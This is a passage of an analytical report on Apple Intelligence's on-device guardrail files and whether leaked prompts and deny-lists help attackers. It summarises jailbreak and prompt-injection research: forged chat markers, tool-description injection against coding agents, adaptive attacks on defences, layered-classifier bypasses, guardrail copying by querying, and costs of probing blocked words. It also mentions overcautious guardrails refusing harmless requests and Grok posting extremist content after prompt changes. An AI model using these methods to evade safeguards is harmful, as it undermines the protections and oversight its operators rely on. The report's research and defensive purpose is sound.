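Tests are much better than files at revealing behaviour that nobody wrote down. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports an experiment in which Apple Intelligence produced 8,000 summaries of texts whose protagonists differed in ethnicity. The summaries mentioned the ethnicity of white protagonists 53% of the time, compared with 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian protagonists. This difference probably comes from the model's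 training, so someone could read every prompt and deny-list on the device without suspecting it.

Testing is least reliable for counting rules, because a rule that nobody triggers remains unknown. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) reports 1,105 keyword rules in Apple's engraving filter, so outsiders can sometimes find many rules, but any such count is a minimum.

Apple's override files contain a test phrase, "granular mango serpent", that a tester without the files could take decades to find by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. A 1,000-word request contains about 1,000 of them, so a tester who sent one request every second, without repeating a phrase, would need about 32 years to try them all. With the file, comex could test the phrase straight away.

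## How much knowing the rules helps an attacker

An attacker who wants Apple's model to write something forbidden needs only one wording that gets through, and can check a wording by sending it. A journalist or censorship researcher who wants to know everything Apple blocks needs the whole list, including entries few attackers have any use for, such as the test phrase "granular mango serpent". A leaked file saves the researcher a lot of work, but how much it saves the attacker depends on which component leaks.

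### What each component gives away

An attacker who reads a deny-list can find terms it misses, such as the plural of an insult when the pattern matches only the singular. They can also run the rules on their own computer and screen thousands of drafts without sending any to the assistant. Because Apple keeps separate lists for each feature, an attacker can pick the feature with the shortest one. In June 2025 that might have been Writing Tools summaries, whose output file had two entries.

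A gap in the list is only something to try, because the guardrail model or the main model may still refuse.

A system prompt helps an attacker mainly through its restrictions and its format. The Siri AI prompt of June 2026 names the kinds of request Apple wants flagged, including harmful requests framed as fiction, so an attacker can see which disguises Apple has anticipated. Knowing the tool names and the vendor's writing style helps with prompt injection, because the model has more trouble telling a hidden instruction from the vendor's text when the two look alike.

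Attackers can sometimes get a prompt without the file that contains it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure with their own instructions. The study found 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction.

The text that reaches a model also contains markers, short codes that separate the vendor's text from the user's text and from tool results. The model learns in training to give more authority to text that follows a system marker. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that injections with forged markers succeeded more often than ordinary ones on every model tested. The gain was small for Grok-2, which puts only a light separator between turns, and larger for Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5, which use explicit markers.

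In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) investigated why forged markers work. Software can convert a marker into the single reserved token used at real boundaries in training, or into several ordinary tokens, as it would with any other text. The team changed only this conversion and kept the attacker's text identical. With ordinary tokens, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. It fell by only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, because that model could still recognise the forged turn by reasoning about its text.

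A vendor can therefore remove much of the value of a leaked marker, without keeping it secret, by changing how its software reads untrusted text. But in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined, the standard option for doing this didn't cover the markers around tool results. Attackers who searched for substitutes also found ordinary tokens that worked on three of the four model families. Those tokens have internal vectors close to the reserved marker's, so someone with the model's weights would know which tokens to try. The tests did not include Apple's model.

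An attacker who has a guardrail model on their own device can also test inputs in private. An online service can log repeated attempts, slow them down or close the account. Agyemang and colleagues made about 82,000 calls to models from Apple's systems on their own equipment, mostly with deliberately altered inputs. On their virtual iPhone, Apple's text-message classifiers took between 13 and 52 milliseconds per message, which allows roughly 19 to 76 tests a second. The guardrail for Apple's language model is probably slower, since it appears to run on a much larger model.

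A local model may also provide a score. Suppose a guardrail blocks anything that scores above 0.85, and a draft scores 0.97. If one change lowers the score to 0.91 and another raises it to 0.98, a tester who can read the scores can keep the first change and continue from there, while a tester with black-box access learns only that all three versions were blocked.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave an automated search the score and verdict of several injection detectors. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. These rates don't measure how much of the success came from having the score rather than from the search itself.

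An attacker with a copy of every layer can also find the messages that work against all of them. The invisible characters changed the Indian English message filter's first label for 13 of 20 messages. They changed the label from its second stage, which sorts messages into categories such as orders and reminders, for 10, but changed both labels for only 5. An attacker who sent the messages without testing them first would change both labels a quarter of the time, while one with copies of both models could find those five and send only those.

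### The cost of doing without the list

The time an attacker saves by having the file is easiest to calculate for a blocked-word list. Suppose a tester without the file tries words from a 10,000-word vocabulary one at a time and gets a clear answer every second.

| Candidates | Number of tests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 likely names and phrases | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Every single word | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
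| Every ordered pair of words | 100 million | 3.2 years |
| Every ordered set of three words | 1 trillion | about 31,700 years |

A leaked list saves an afternoon of testing for single words and about three years for pairs of words. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions, several of which make testing look harder than it is.

A sensible tester would try the likeliest pairs first instead of going in alphabetical order. One interested in politics would start with the names of national leaders and their main rivals, and would probably find most of the 12 politicians from the 2025 files within the first 17 minutes. Using ten devices in parallel would also cut the 3.2 years to about four months. The file would still be the only practical source for entries that nobody would guess, such as the misspelling of Jacinda Ardern's name.

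Testing many pairs at once saves far more time. A text of 1,000 words contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so about 100,000 texts, arranged to avoid repeating pairs, would cover every pair. At one text a second, that takes about 28 hours, plus about ten further tests to isolate each blocked pair. The tester would first have to exclude words that are blocked on their own. The method also assumes that the guardrail model accepts long nonsense texts and that it checks 1,000 words as quickly as two. Neither is certain. Apple's guardrails have blocked questions about where to pitch a tent, so they may also block nonsense.

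The search also takes longer because Apple's lists differ by feature and sometimes by region, so a tester who has finished searching one feature may have to start again for the next. Rules that apply only to output are slower to test because the tester has to get the model to write the phrase, and the model may refuse or paraphrase it.

Replacement rules are the hardest to find by testing because they don't cause an error. The tester has to know what the model would have written and notice that some of it has changed. If the model's wording varies, one comparison isn't enough, and repeating every pair five times would take about 16 years. Someone who has the file can read both the original phrase and its replacement.

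An attacker with a particular request in mind avoids nearly all of this testing. The request may contain a dozen words that might be blocked, and testing those takes 12 seconds.

### Experiments with informed attackers

*Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could process pictures. The researchers got the model to disclose its system prompt, then used the same model to look for weaknesses in that prompt, write jailbreaks based on them, and revise the ones that failed.

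Researchers tried to make GPT-4V name the people in 100 photographs of public figures, which OpenAI had trained it to refuse to do. Asking directly never worked, and neither did a combination of two well-known jailbreak techniques. Jailbreaks based on the system prompt produced a real person's name for 59% of the photographs in English, 5% in Chinese and none in Thai. After the researchers edited these jailbreaks by hand, the rates rose to 99%, 82% and 54%.

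The 99% result is weak evidence of how much knowing the system prompt helps an attacker, because the editing added a made-up scenario that the earlier attempts lacked. That scenario might have worked without any knowledge of the prompt. A smaller comparison is more informative. In it, the method produced a working jailbreak within two rounds 27% of the time with the prompt and never without it. But Wu and colleagues don't give the number of attempts behind these rates, and elsewhere in the paper they report the 27% rate as 39%.

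GPT-4V is long out of date, and later experiments have compared informed and uninformed attackers more carefully. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands. The attacker offers the agent a new tool and hides an instruction in the tool's description. A language model writes the description and revises it based on the agent's response, for up to 20 rounds.

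The team simulated five commercial agents using their leaked prompts and Claude 4 Sonnet. It tested each agent 100 times, with 10 malicious commands and 10 ordinary user requests for each command. These are the shares of tests in which the agent carried out the command:

| Simulated agent | No prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
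| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

On average, a related or outdated prompt was as useful as the exact one. If that holds for other assistants, a vendor can't undo a leak by rewording its prompt in the next update. Apple's 2024 prompts might then still help someone attack the same features today, if Apple has kept the general approach.

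The average gain of 50 points probably overstates what an attacker loses without the prompt. Handwritten tool descriptions from earlier research, which Xie and colleagues adapted to each command, succeeded 50% of the time in the same simulation. The attack also exploited the model as well as the prompt. When the team kept its best descriptions but replaced Claude with GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini-2.5-pro, the average success rate fell from 87% to 26%. The attack's average success rate against the real products was 50%, but the team did not run the uninformed version of its search on them.

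Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted the attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%. Knowledge of the defences doesn't explain the whole increase, because the adapted attacks also used much more computing power and could be refined after each failure.

One of the 12 defences, MELON, allows a cleaner comparison. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the content, not the user. An automated search given no information about this method got past MELON 76% of the time. When given the full design and code, the search succeeded 95% of the time, after finding a way to make the hidden instruction behave differently during the second run.

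*The Attacker Moves Second* also contains the best evidence that attackers can do without such knowledge. In an online competition, more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences with only limited information and feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. However, so many people attacking the same defence is a demanding test, and the result doesn't show how likely one person would be to succeed in an evening.

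McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a system with the layers arranged as Apple describes, with one classifier checking the main model's input and another checking its output. They set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, which would be too strict for most products. A standard jailbreak method, which rewrites requests to make them persuasive, failed on every harmful request in their main test, even with 40 attempts at each.

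The researchers then let the attacker see which layer had blocked a request, so the attacker could defeat the layers one at a time. The best version of this attack succeeded on 71% of requests. In another test, the attacker developed the attack on a home-made imitation of the system and then used it on the real one, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. The attacker had some help in that test, because the researchers had checked which transferred attacks worked best on the individual classifiers.

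The transferred attack took 15 hours of computing on a high-end Nvidia chip to develop, compared with 507 for the attack that got 71%. One reason for the difference may be that the classifiers in the imitation gave the attacker a score for each attempt, while the real system only accepted or rejected it.

Apple's error types distinguish a guardrail block from a refusal by the main model, which gives developers part of the information that the 71% attack used. A device owner who extracts Apple's guardrail models wouldn't need to imitate them. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to expose their safeguard models or anything closely related to them, but this is difficult when the safeguard runs on the customer's phone.

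Some knowledge, such as the names of the user and the model, helps an attacker very little. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an injection was 4.1% more successful when it named both correctly and slightly less successful when it used wrong names. Correct names only make an instruction a little more convincing, unlike a description of how MELON works, which shows the attacker what to avoid.

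### Copying a guardrail by querying it

An attacker who can't extract a guardrail model may be able to train a copy of it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, spending less than $85 on usage fees.

The researchers began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. In each round, it answered a set of jailbreak or injection prompts, the commercial system scored its answers, and the researchers trained it to raise its scores. They then picked the prompts on which the two systems differed most and had the small model combine and vary them into new ones. This concentrated the training on borderline cases, which an attacker most needs to understand.

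The main result, that the copies matched the originals at a rate above 0.92, is weaker than it sounds because it comes from a multiple-choice test about ethical values. Two systems can both rank honesty above loyalty and still differ on whether to block a particular message.

The answers ChatGPT and the copy gave to harmful prompts are a more relevant test. On the jailbreak prompts, the safety classifier LlamaGuard gave ChatGPT's answers an average harm score of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201. The scores were closer on the injection prompts, at 0.164 for ChatGPT and 0.219 for the copy, and GPT-4o judged the copy's answers slightly less harmful than ChatGPT's. A copy that allows more than the original would mislead an attacker, because some wording that worked on the copy would fail on the real system.

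Yao and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they also couldn't separate the guardrail from the main model's own training. They copied the overall behaviour of each service, which may be just as useful to someone planning a jailbreak.

Suggested defenses include watching for suspicious series of queries, giving less informative refusals to unusual requests, and changing the rules over time. Apple can do the last two on a phone, but it can't watch queries that never leave the device. At one prompt per second, a Mac could run all 3,600 prompts in the jailbreak training set through Apple's guardrails in an hour. Encrypting the guardrail model doesn't prevent this, because the method needs only the model's answers.

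### Is a leaked file a map?

Publishing the rules helps attackers in some of the cases above, but matters little in others because the guardrails often fail even against uninformed attackers. On the simulated Trae agent, the uninformed attack almost always failed, and knowing the exact prompt raised its success rate by 72 percentage points. On Cline, where the uninformed attack already worked 61% of the time, knowing the exact prompt added only 10 points.

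For Apple Intelligence before version 26.4, the evidence better supports the view that knowing the rules helps an attacker little. RSAC's attack succeeded 76% of the time, apparently without any of the extracted files, so the files could have raised its success rate by at most 24 points. CyCraft's 99.5% defense score is weak evidence that the files could help much more, because it came from jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to Apple's guardrails.

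Knowing the rules could become more useful to attackers as guardrails improve. If Apple's update reduced RSAC's success rate to 10%, knowing the remaining rules could help far more than it did in 2025. A leak may therefore weaken security considerably for a vendor with strong guardrails, though it makes little difference when guardrails are weak.

Attackers can also save effort in ways that success rates don't show. An attacker whose success rate rises from 76% to 95% fails about one time in 20 instead of one in four. This matters little to someone experimenting on their own phone, who can try again, but more to someone sending a single email to a stranger. The sender can still rehearse on an identical phone first.

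The evidence is weakest for deny-lists. Wu and Xie gave attackers system prompts, Nasr gave them the design of a defence, and McKenzie let them practise on similar classifiers, but none gave them a list of blocked words. The argument that Apple's lists help with jailbreaks therefore rests on reasoning about gaps and on the cost calculation, which suggests a small saving for anyone with a specific request.

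No published experiment appears to have compared attackers who have the files of an operating system's assistant with attackers who don't. Agyemang and colleagues came closest. They extracted Apple models and attacked them, but they had no comparison group of attackers without the models.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit people with similar skills, give them identical phones with the same software, and assign them at random to four groups:

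- people who can only use the phone
- people who also have the current prompts and deny-lists
- people who have prompts and deny-lists from a year earlier
- people who have the current files and a guardrail model they can run separately

Everyone would get the same forbidden requests and the same time limit. The researchers would first send each request undisguised, to confirm that the phone blocks it. They would then try each group's best attempts on an untouched phone, and record the successes, attempts and hours spent.

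The size of the experiment depends on the difference it needs to detect. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual formula gives about 50 independent attempts per group to distinguish 76% from 95%, and nearly 1,700 per group to distinguish 76% from 80%. Automated attackers would make the larger experiment practical, though they might miss ideas that people would have.

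If the people with year-old files did as well as those with current ones, Apple would gain little by changing its rules after a leak. If only the people with the guardrail model did better than those with just a phone, the published word lists and prompts would be a minor risk, and Apple would be wiser to focus on protecting the model.

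## What disclosure costs vendors and gives the public

In August 2024 a reader of Tsai's blog asked what would happen if someone edited Apple's newly discovered prompts to produce bad results, and warned of a "PR nightmare". The reaction was milder. Most people made jokes, and at least one Apple news site was complimentary. The decrypted word lists of 2025 drew angrier comments, mainly from programmers on discussion forums. Nobody appears to have measured whether either disclosure affected Apple's sales or its customers' trust, so the only evidence of embarrassment is what people wrote.

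### What people objected to

John, in *Hilarious AI prompts discovered inside Apple Intelligence*, called the 2024 prompts a "motivating pep talk". Willison was amused that Apple said "please" to its model. A writer Tsai quotes joked that Apple's "special sauce" was a paragraph of text, written the way everyone else does it. Companies normally instruct language models in ordinary sentences, so the joke is also a fair defence of Apple. AppleInsider, in *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster*, took the same text as a sign that Apple had been careful.

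Other readers doubted that the instructions could work. One Reddit user quoted by John thought the prompts were too wordy to be effective. Another said "Do not hallucinate" was hilarious unless Apple had trained the model to treat the phrase as a kind of code. The phrase may work roughly that way if Apple trained an adapter on the same prompt.

There is good evidence that plain instructions can change a model's output. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt that called for a specific response on a political topic. That explanation is convenient for xAI, but it fits a sudden change on a single subject.

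The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, the model says it can't draw Sonic, the video-game character, and offers a comet-tailed axolotl on a skateboard instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, sent the model the same request and got almost the same answer, including the axolotl. He tried it only once, but the model is unlikely to have chosen that animal independently of the prompt.

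These cases don't show that "Do not hallucinate" works. A model can easily raise a topic or copy an example when instructed, but it often has no reliable way to detect that it is making something up. CyCraft's test of capital letters on Apple's model is more relevant, but it concerned safety policies and the gain was small. AppleInsider's conclusion that the prompts may reduce invented facts but can't prevent them seems right.

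The politicians' names on the 2025 lists drew more serious objections. A commenter in trebligdivad's thread accused Apple of "actively steering public thought". Another, avianlyric, replied that high-risk industries have long given politicians special treatment, and that people attribute a model's output to the company that built it. Mac owners can still write anything about a politician, because a rule on Apple's model restricts only what Apple's software writes.

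A third commenter accepted special treatment but wanted companies to be open about it. The commenter avianlyric, who claimed to have worked in a bank team that made similar decisions about customers, replied that explaining those decisions had brought support staff more abuse. The risk of abuse is a reason not to justify every refusal to every customer, but it is a much weaker reason for Apple to say nothing about why a file contains the names of prime ministers. Apple's silence probably made the criticism worse, because readers saw the names without an explanation and came up with their own.

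Some people said the lists were only for show, because Apple blocked words about death but apparently not "unalive". Defenders compared word filters to padlocks, which deter casual thieves even though a determined one can open them. Others thought Apple wanted evidence that it had made an effort in case it was sued, which is close to agreeing that the lists were for show.

The padlock argument applies to users trying to get round a filter, so it matters less for the file that prompted the complaint, which seems to cover automatic summaries. A relative who writes to say that someone has died isn't trying to evade anything and will probably use an ordinary word. The filter can therefore be useful most of the time, though a teenager's message containing "unalive" might still get a cheerful summary.

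### What Apple said and what it changed

Apple doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either the 2024 prompts or the decrypted lists. AppleInsider had obtained the summary prompts from people familiar with the project before Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, and had paraphrased them in an earlier report. Apple therefore had some warning that its prompts interested people, but it still shipped readable prompts in July, so it may not have considered them very sensitive.

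Apple has been more forthcoming with developers who complain about blocked requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer apologised for "all the headaches" and said the company was working to reduce false alarms. The engineer asked for prompts the guardrails had wrongly refused, and suggested the permissive setting for summarising news.

*Safety and Best Practices*, a guide for app developers, describes the guardrails as somewhat more relaxed by the time iOS 26 came out. This is one developer's impression, but it is consistent with what the engineer had promised. But in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently*, a developer reported that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple recommended filing a report and didn't say whether anything had changed.

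The table separates what Apple or the people who reported a problem have described as a response from changes that only came afterwards.

| Disclosure or complaint | Documented response | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable prompts, August 2024 | None known | None known to be connected |
| Decrypted word lists, mid-2025 | None known | None known to be connected |
| Wrongly blocked prompts, summer 2025 | Apology, a workaround and a request for examples | Guardrails seemed more relaxed by launch |
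| RSAC's injection attack, October 2025 | Stronger protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 | None known beyond the fix |
| Reusable Private Cloud Compute tokens | Clearer documentation | None known |
| Keyboard list, September 2026 | A general statement about offensive suggestions | None known |

Apple mostly responded when someone reported a fault that its staff could reproduce. It is not known to have responded to the exposure of the readable prompts or the decrypted word lists, and it gave only a general statement in response to the keyboard list.

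In an older case, it is unclear whether disclosure led Apple to change its engraving filter. Citizen Lab reported in August 2021 that Apple was applying Chinese political censorship to engravings in Taiwan. Six months later, Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) found that Apple had stopped this in Taiwan but still blocked political terms in Hong Kong. The timing suggests that the 2021 report had an effect, but Apple could have had its own reasons, and the same publicity didn't end the blocking in Hong Kong.

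### Careless packaging or a cost of development

In August 2026 Apple gave developers the release candidate, or nearly final version, of macOS Tahoe 26.7. It contained references to a folding iPhone, a home hub and several other unannounced products, along with a video of AirPods with cameras. LBC's *Apple accidentally leaks footage of camera–enabled AirPods in latest software update* (2026) noted that Apple had not yet made a statement.

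Bloomberg's reporting is the source of two different explanations for the leak. Letem světem Applem's *Jak mohl Apple nechat v betě macOS uniknout tolik novinek* (2026), a Czech account, emphasises that Apple's software needs identifiers for future devices long before they go on sale, so that engineers can test the two together. The more products Apple develops at once, the more traces it leaves. MacRumors' *How Apple Leaked Itself* (2026) reports a theory from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that someone merged an internal version of the software, which supported unannounced hardware, into the version meant for release.

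Preparing software early could plausibly explain the identifiers but not the video, since a Mac doesn't need a demonstration of unreleased earphones. PhoneArena argued that the mistake must have got through every internal review, because a release candidate is the version Apple regards as finished. AppleInsider's *How Apple leaked product plans and even a video in a beta* (2026) blamed a single macOS mistake that Apple had been making for years.

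The 2026 leak had precedents. Reisinger (2016) described hidden images of an unreleased laptop in a macOS security update in *Apple Has Mistakenly Unveiled the New MacBook Pro and Touchbar*. In *Unearthed TV News Clip Recounts One of Apple's Biggest Leaks*, MacRumors (2017) recalled that Apple had accidentally published HomePod speaker software containing references to an unreleased iPhone and Apple Watch. All but one of the products in the 2026 leak had also appeared in earlier Apple software.

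Apple could keep most of this material out of its releases until launch day. But it has to ship any prompt or deny-list that a feature uses on the device, because the feature needs the file every time it runs. In 2024, Apple could control only how easy those files were to read.

The company could also have checked the files' contents. Proofreading would have caught the misspellings of "harassment" in the image prompt and of Jacinda Ardern's name in the 2025 lists. A company that expects outsiders to read its files can avoid some embarrassment this way without hiding anything.

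Leaks of guardrail files also harm Apple less than leaks of product plans do. In an account published by Fortune (2018), Apple warned that news of an unreleased product can reduce sales of the current one and give rivals more time to respond. Leaking a list of swear words has neither effect. The prompts that AppleInsider obtained early were closer to a product leak, because they revealed features that Apple had not announced. By the time a Reddit user found prompts in the beta, testers were already using many of those features.

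### What the public gains

The most practical benefit of disclosure is to people whose harmless requests fail. A developer in *FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3* reported a guardrail error for a sentence about the television series *Murderbot*. A rule that matches "murder" only as a separate word would not match "Murderbot". With access to the current rules, the developer could check the sentence against them and would know to suspect the guardrail model if none matched.

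Without the files, developers have to guess what triggers a block. The maker of a mail app called DoomMail solved its problem by asking the model to summarise "the text" instead of "the content". Another developer found that a personal journal entry about a violent crime against a friend caused an error. That developer considered using a different model for such material and asked Apple for errors that identify the offending content. Specific errors would solve much of the problem without requiring vendors to publish a whole list, and they could also cover blocks by a guardrail model.

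Dated copies of the files would help explain changes over time. In *Foundation Models*, the maker of a journaling app reported that the same app worked on iOS 26 but repeatedly met refusals on the iOS 27 beta. If the prompts and deny-lists were identical in both versions, the developer could suspect the new model. The same comparison could show whether a rule blocked the snooker player Judd Trump.

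Researchers can use recovered lists to check for political or regional bias. Citizen Lab did not have the list when it studied Apple's engraving filter, so it automatically submitted to Apple's online store words from a collection of hundreds of thousands censored elsewhere. A recovered file would include the rules that nobody thought to test, at least for the parts of the filter that use word lists.

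Testing can reveal inconsistencies even when a blocked-word list isn't public. Journalists cited by Citizen Lab found that Apple refused to engrave common swear words on its products but allowed "NAZI". A public list would have made that omission easy to spot, but only tests of the whole system can show that nothing else blocks the word.

Censorship in China gives researchers a particular reason to compare the assistant's files on phones sold in different regions. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), the Chinese version must refuse at least 95% of 2,000 questions designed to elicit censored information. Apple had already applied mainland political censorship to product engravings in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The comparison could show whether the word lists also extend censorship beyond the mainland, but it would miss restrictions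 in the model or on a server.

Outsiders can also compare Apple's stated policy with its shipped rules. Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI* describes an Apple safety taxonomy with 12 main categories and 51 subcategories, while Apple's 2025 report has 6 main categories and 58 subcategories. The image-checking prompt from 2024 also has 12 categories, but it lists hate and offensive words separately, whereas the taxonomy groups hate speech, stereotypes and slurs together. Apple evidently did not just copy its policy headings into the prompt. The override files depart further from the policy, since some of their safety rules correct the capitalisation of product names.

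### The case against publishing everything

The GitHub copy of Apple's lists is a machine-readable collection of slurs from several languages. Someone running a small forum could use it to build a filter, and someone else could use it to find insults. Most of the words were already easy to find, so the added harm is probably small. But people targeted by those words have good reason to dislike an organized public collection of them. A researcher can report on a list's gaps without reproducing every entry.

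Publishing prompts or word lists can also help people get around a filter, though the evidence is stronger for prompts. If Apple published its rules, some users would find substitutes for blocked words sooner. But hiding a list doesn't prevent evasion, since people came up with "unalive" without a leaked list.

Third, readers may misinterpret the files, for example by assuming that one feature's rules apply everywhere or by mistaking a test phrase for a secret code. Apple could reduce this risk by publishing a short explanation of each file's feature, region, date and purpose. It could share the slurs only with researchers and let everyone else check whether a sentence of their own would be blocked. This would provide the main public benefits with less of the harm, though outsiders would still have to trust that Apple had described the files accurately.

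The case for publishing system prompts is stronger than the case for publishing blocked-word lists, because prompts contain few or no slurs and people have repeatedly recovered them anyway. But prompts help with some attacks, so a vendor might reasonably publish the general rules and withhold details of its tools.

### Vendors that publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing system prompts for its Claude apps on 26 August 2024, a few weeks after the Reddit user found Apple's. There is no evidence that the discovery led Anthropic to publish. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, welcomed the prompts as a kind of documentation that providers hadn't thought to write. ITPro reported that experts broadly approved and saw the move as an attempt to gain an advantage over competitors such as OpenAI.

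Anthropic's published prompts for Claude 4 left out the tool instructions, so Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, relied on a leak for them. He compared system prompts to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did something foolish. A vendor that publishes its prompts therefore gives outsiders a partial record of its model's past faults.

Anthropic currently publishes only some of its system prompts. According to its *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. The published updates don't apply to the API that developers use to build on Claude. In September 2026, Willison said that Anthropic also didn't publish prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

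Willison also noticed that the rules for ending abusive conversations had disappeared from the published text. When he asked Claude about them, it described the rules and attributed them to a separate block added after the core prompt. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it withholds other versions.

Anthropic publishes dated changes to its system prompts, which outsiders can track. Willison built a system that checks for new prompts every day and summarises the differences, using an OpenAI model so that Claude wouldn't be summarising its own instructions. He found a long new rule against reproducing song lyrics, which appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic, and he doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Publishing prompts therefore invites guesses about a company's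 legal worries, which Anthropic has so far been willing to accept.

xAI started publishing because of a scandal. The Decoder (2025) reports that its statement of 16 May 2025 blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's replies about South Africa, as the company had done after an incident in February. According to IT-Online, xAI promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change. This is a documented response, unlike the changes that merely followed Apple's disclosures.

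In July, within two months of the promise, Grok made antisemitic posts. xAI blamed them on another set of instructions, including a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. He criticised xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

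xAI's GitHub page still lists a public collection of prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes templates for the main assistant, search summaries and a feature that explains posts. Neither establishes that the files match what Grok uses today, and after July 2025 that is the main question about them.

Other companies had not followed by July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no such transparency at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek let people download their models and write their own prompts, but didn't disclose the prompts they used in their own hosted services.

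Anthropic has published its prompts for two years, which suggests that a vendor can tolerate readers studying them. This doesn't show what would happen if a vendor published a deny-list, which is a different kind of file from a core prompt. The xAI case also shows that files recovered from a device are easier to verify than a company's repository. Readers have to trust that a repository is complete and current, while anyone with the same version of macOS in August 2024 could open the folder and check the files.

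## Whether guardrail rules can stay secret on a user's device

A vendor that wants to keep its rules secret has to hide them on hardware its customers own. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which an army can easily change, should need to be secret. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and apply it to most modern encryption.

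The method behind a deny-list (comparing text with the list) is obvious, so the list itself is the secret. It makes a poor secret key because it has to contain words that people use, while a good key is random. A vendor also can't replace the whole list after a leak, because it still needs to block the same insults.

Software that applies a blocked-word list has to read the list, or at least test text against it, and the device's owner can watch it do so. Encrypting the list therefore doesn't keep it secret. A vendor can make the reading harder to watch, move it off the device, or store the rules in a form that software can test text against but not read.

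### Encrypting the files

Apple's encryption for Core ML models is the best-documented example of protecting a model on a user's device. Apple offers this encryption to outside developers but hasn't said whether it protects its own guardrail models the same way. According to BlueFalconHD, Apple's safety override files use a separate system.

Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for developers, explains how to encrypt an app's model. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and Apple's server generates the key, keeps it and sends back a copy. The developer then adds an `--encrypt` flag to the project, as Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes, and Xcode encrypts the compiled model. When the app first loads the model on a customer's device, the operating system fetches the key and stores it there. Later loads need no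 network connection, and the decrypted model exists only in memory.

Encryption hides the model from someone who unpacks the app or copies the disk, but it is less effective against an owner with a debugger. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) tried to recover an encrypted model from an iOS app. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key, and its code was so heavily disguised that he couldn't extract the key. He then attached a debugger to the running app and made it apply the model to inputs he chose.

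The encryption protected the model's weights but didn't hide its behaviour. That partly protects a company that sells a model, because a thief can't simply copy it into a rival app. It is much less useful for a guardrail, because someone planning a jailbreak mainly wants to know which inputs pass. One consultant's failure to get the key also doesn't prove that nobody could, and BlueFalconHD recovered the key to Apple's override files in 2025.

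Encryption can also make a model unavailable to honest users. In *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a developer who hadn't changed any code reported that models in a released app suddenly stopped working because Apple's server had no record of their key. Another developer, in *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, found that a 2019 Intel MacBook Air could load a model only if it was unencrypted. The device also downloads the key when the app first loads the model, not at installation, so someone who installs an app at home and first opens it on a plane may be unable to use the model.

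These failures would be worse for a guardrail. Apple's system appears to treat a missing safety model as a violation, so a lost key could disable every feature that depends on that model.

### Obfuscating the code

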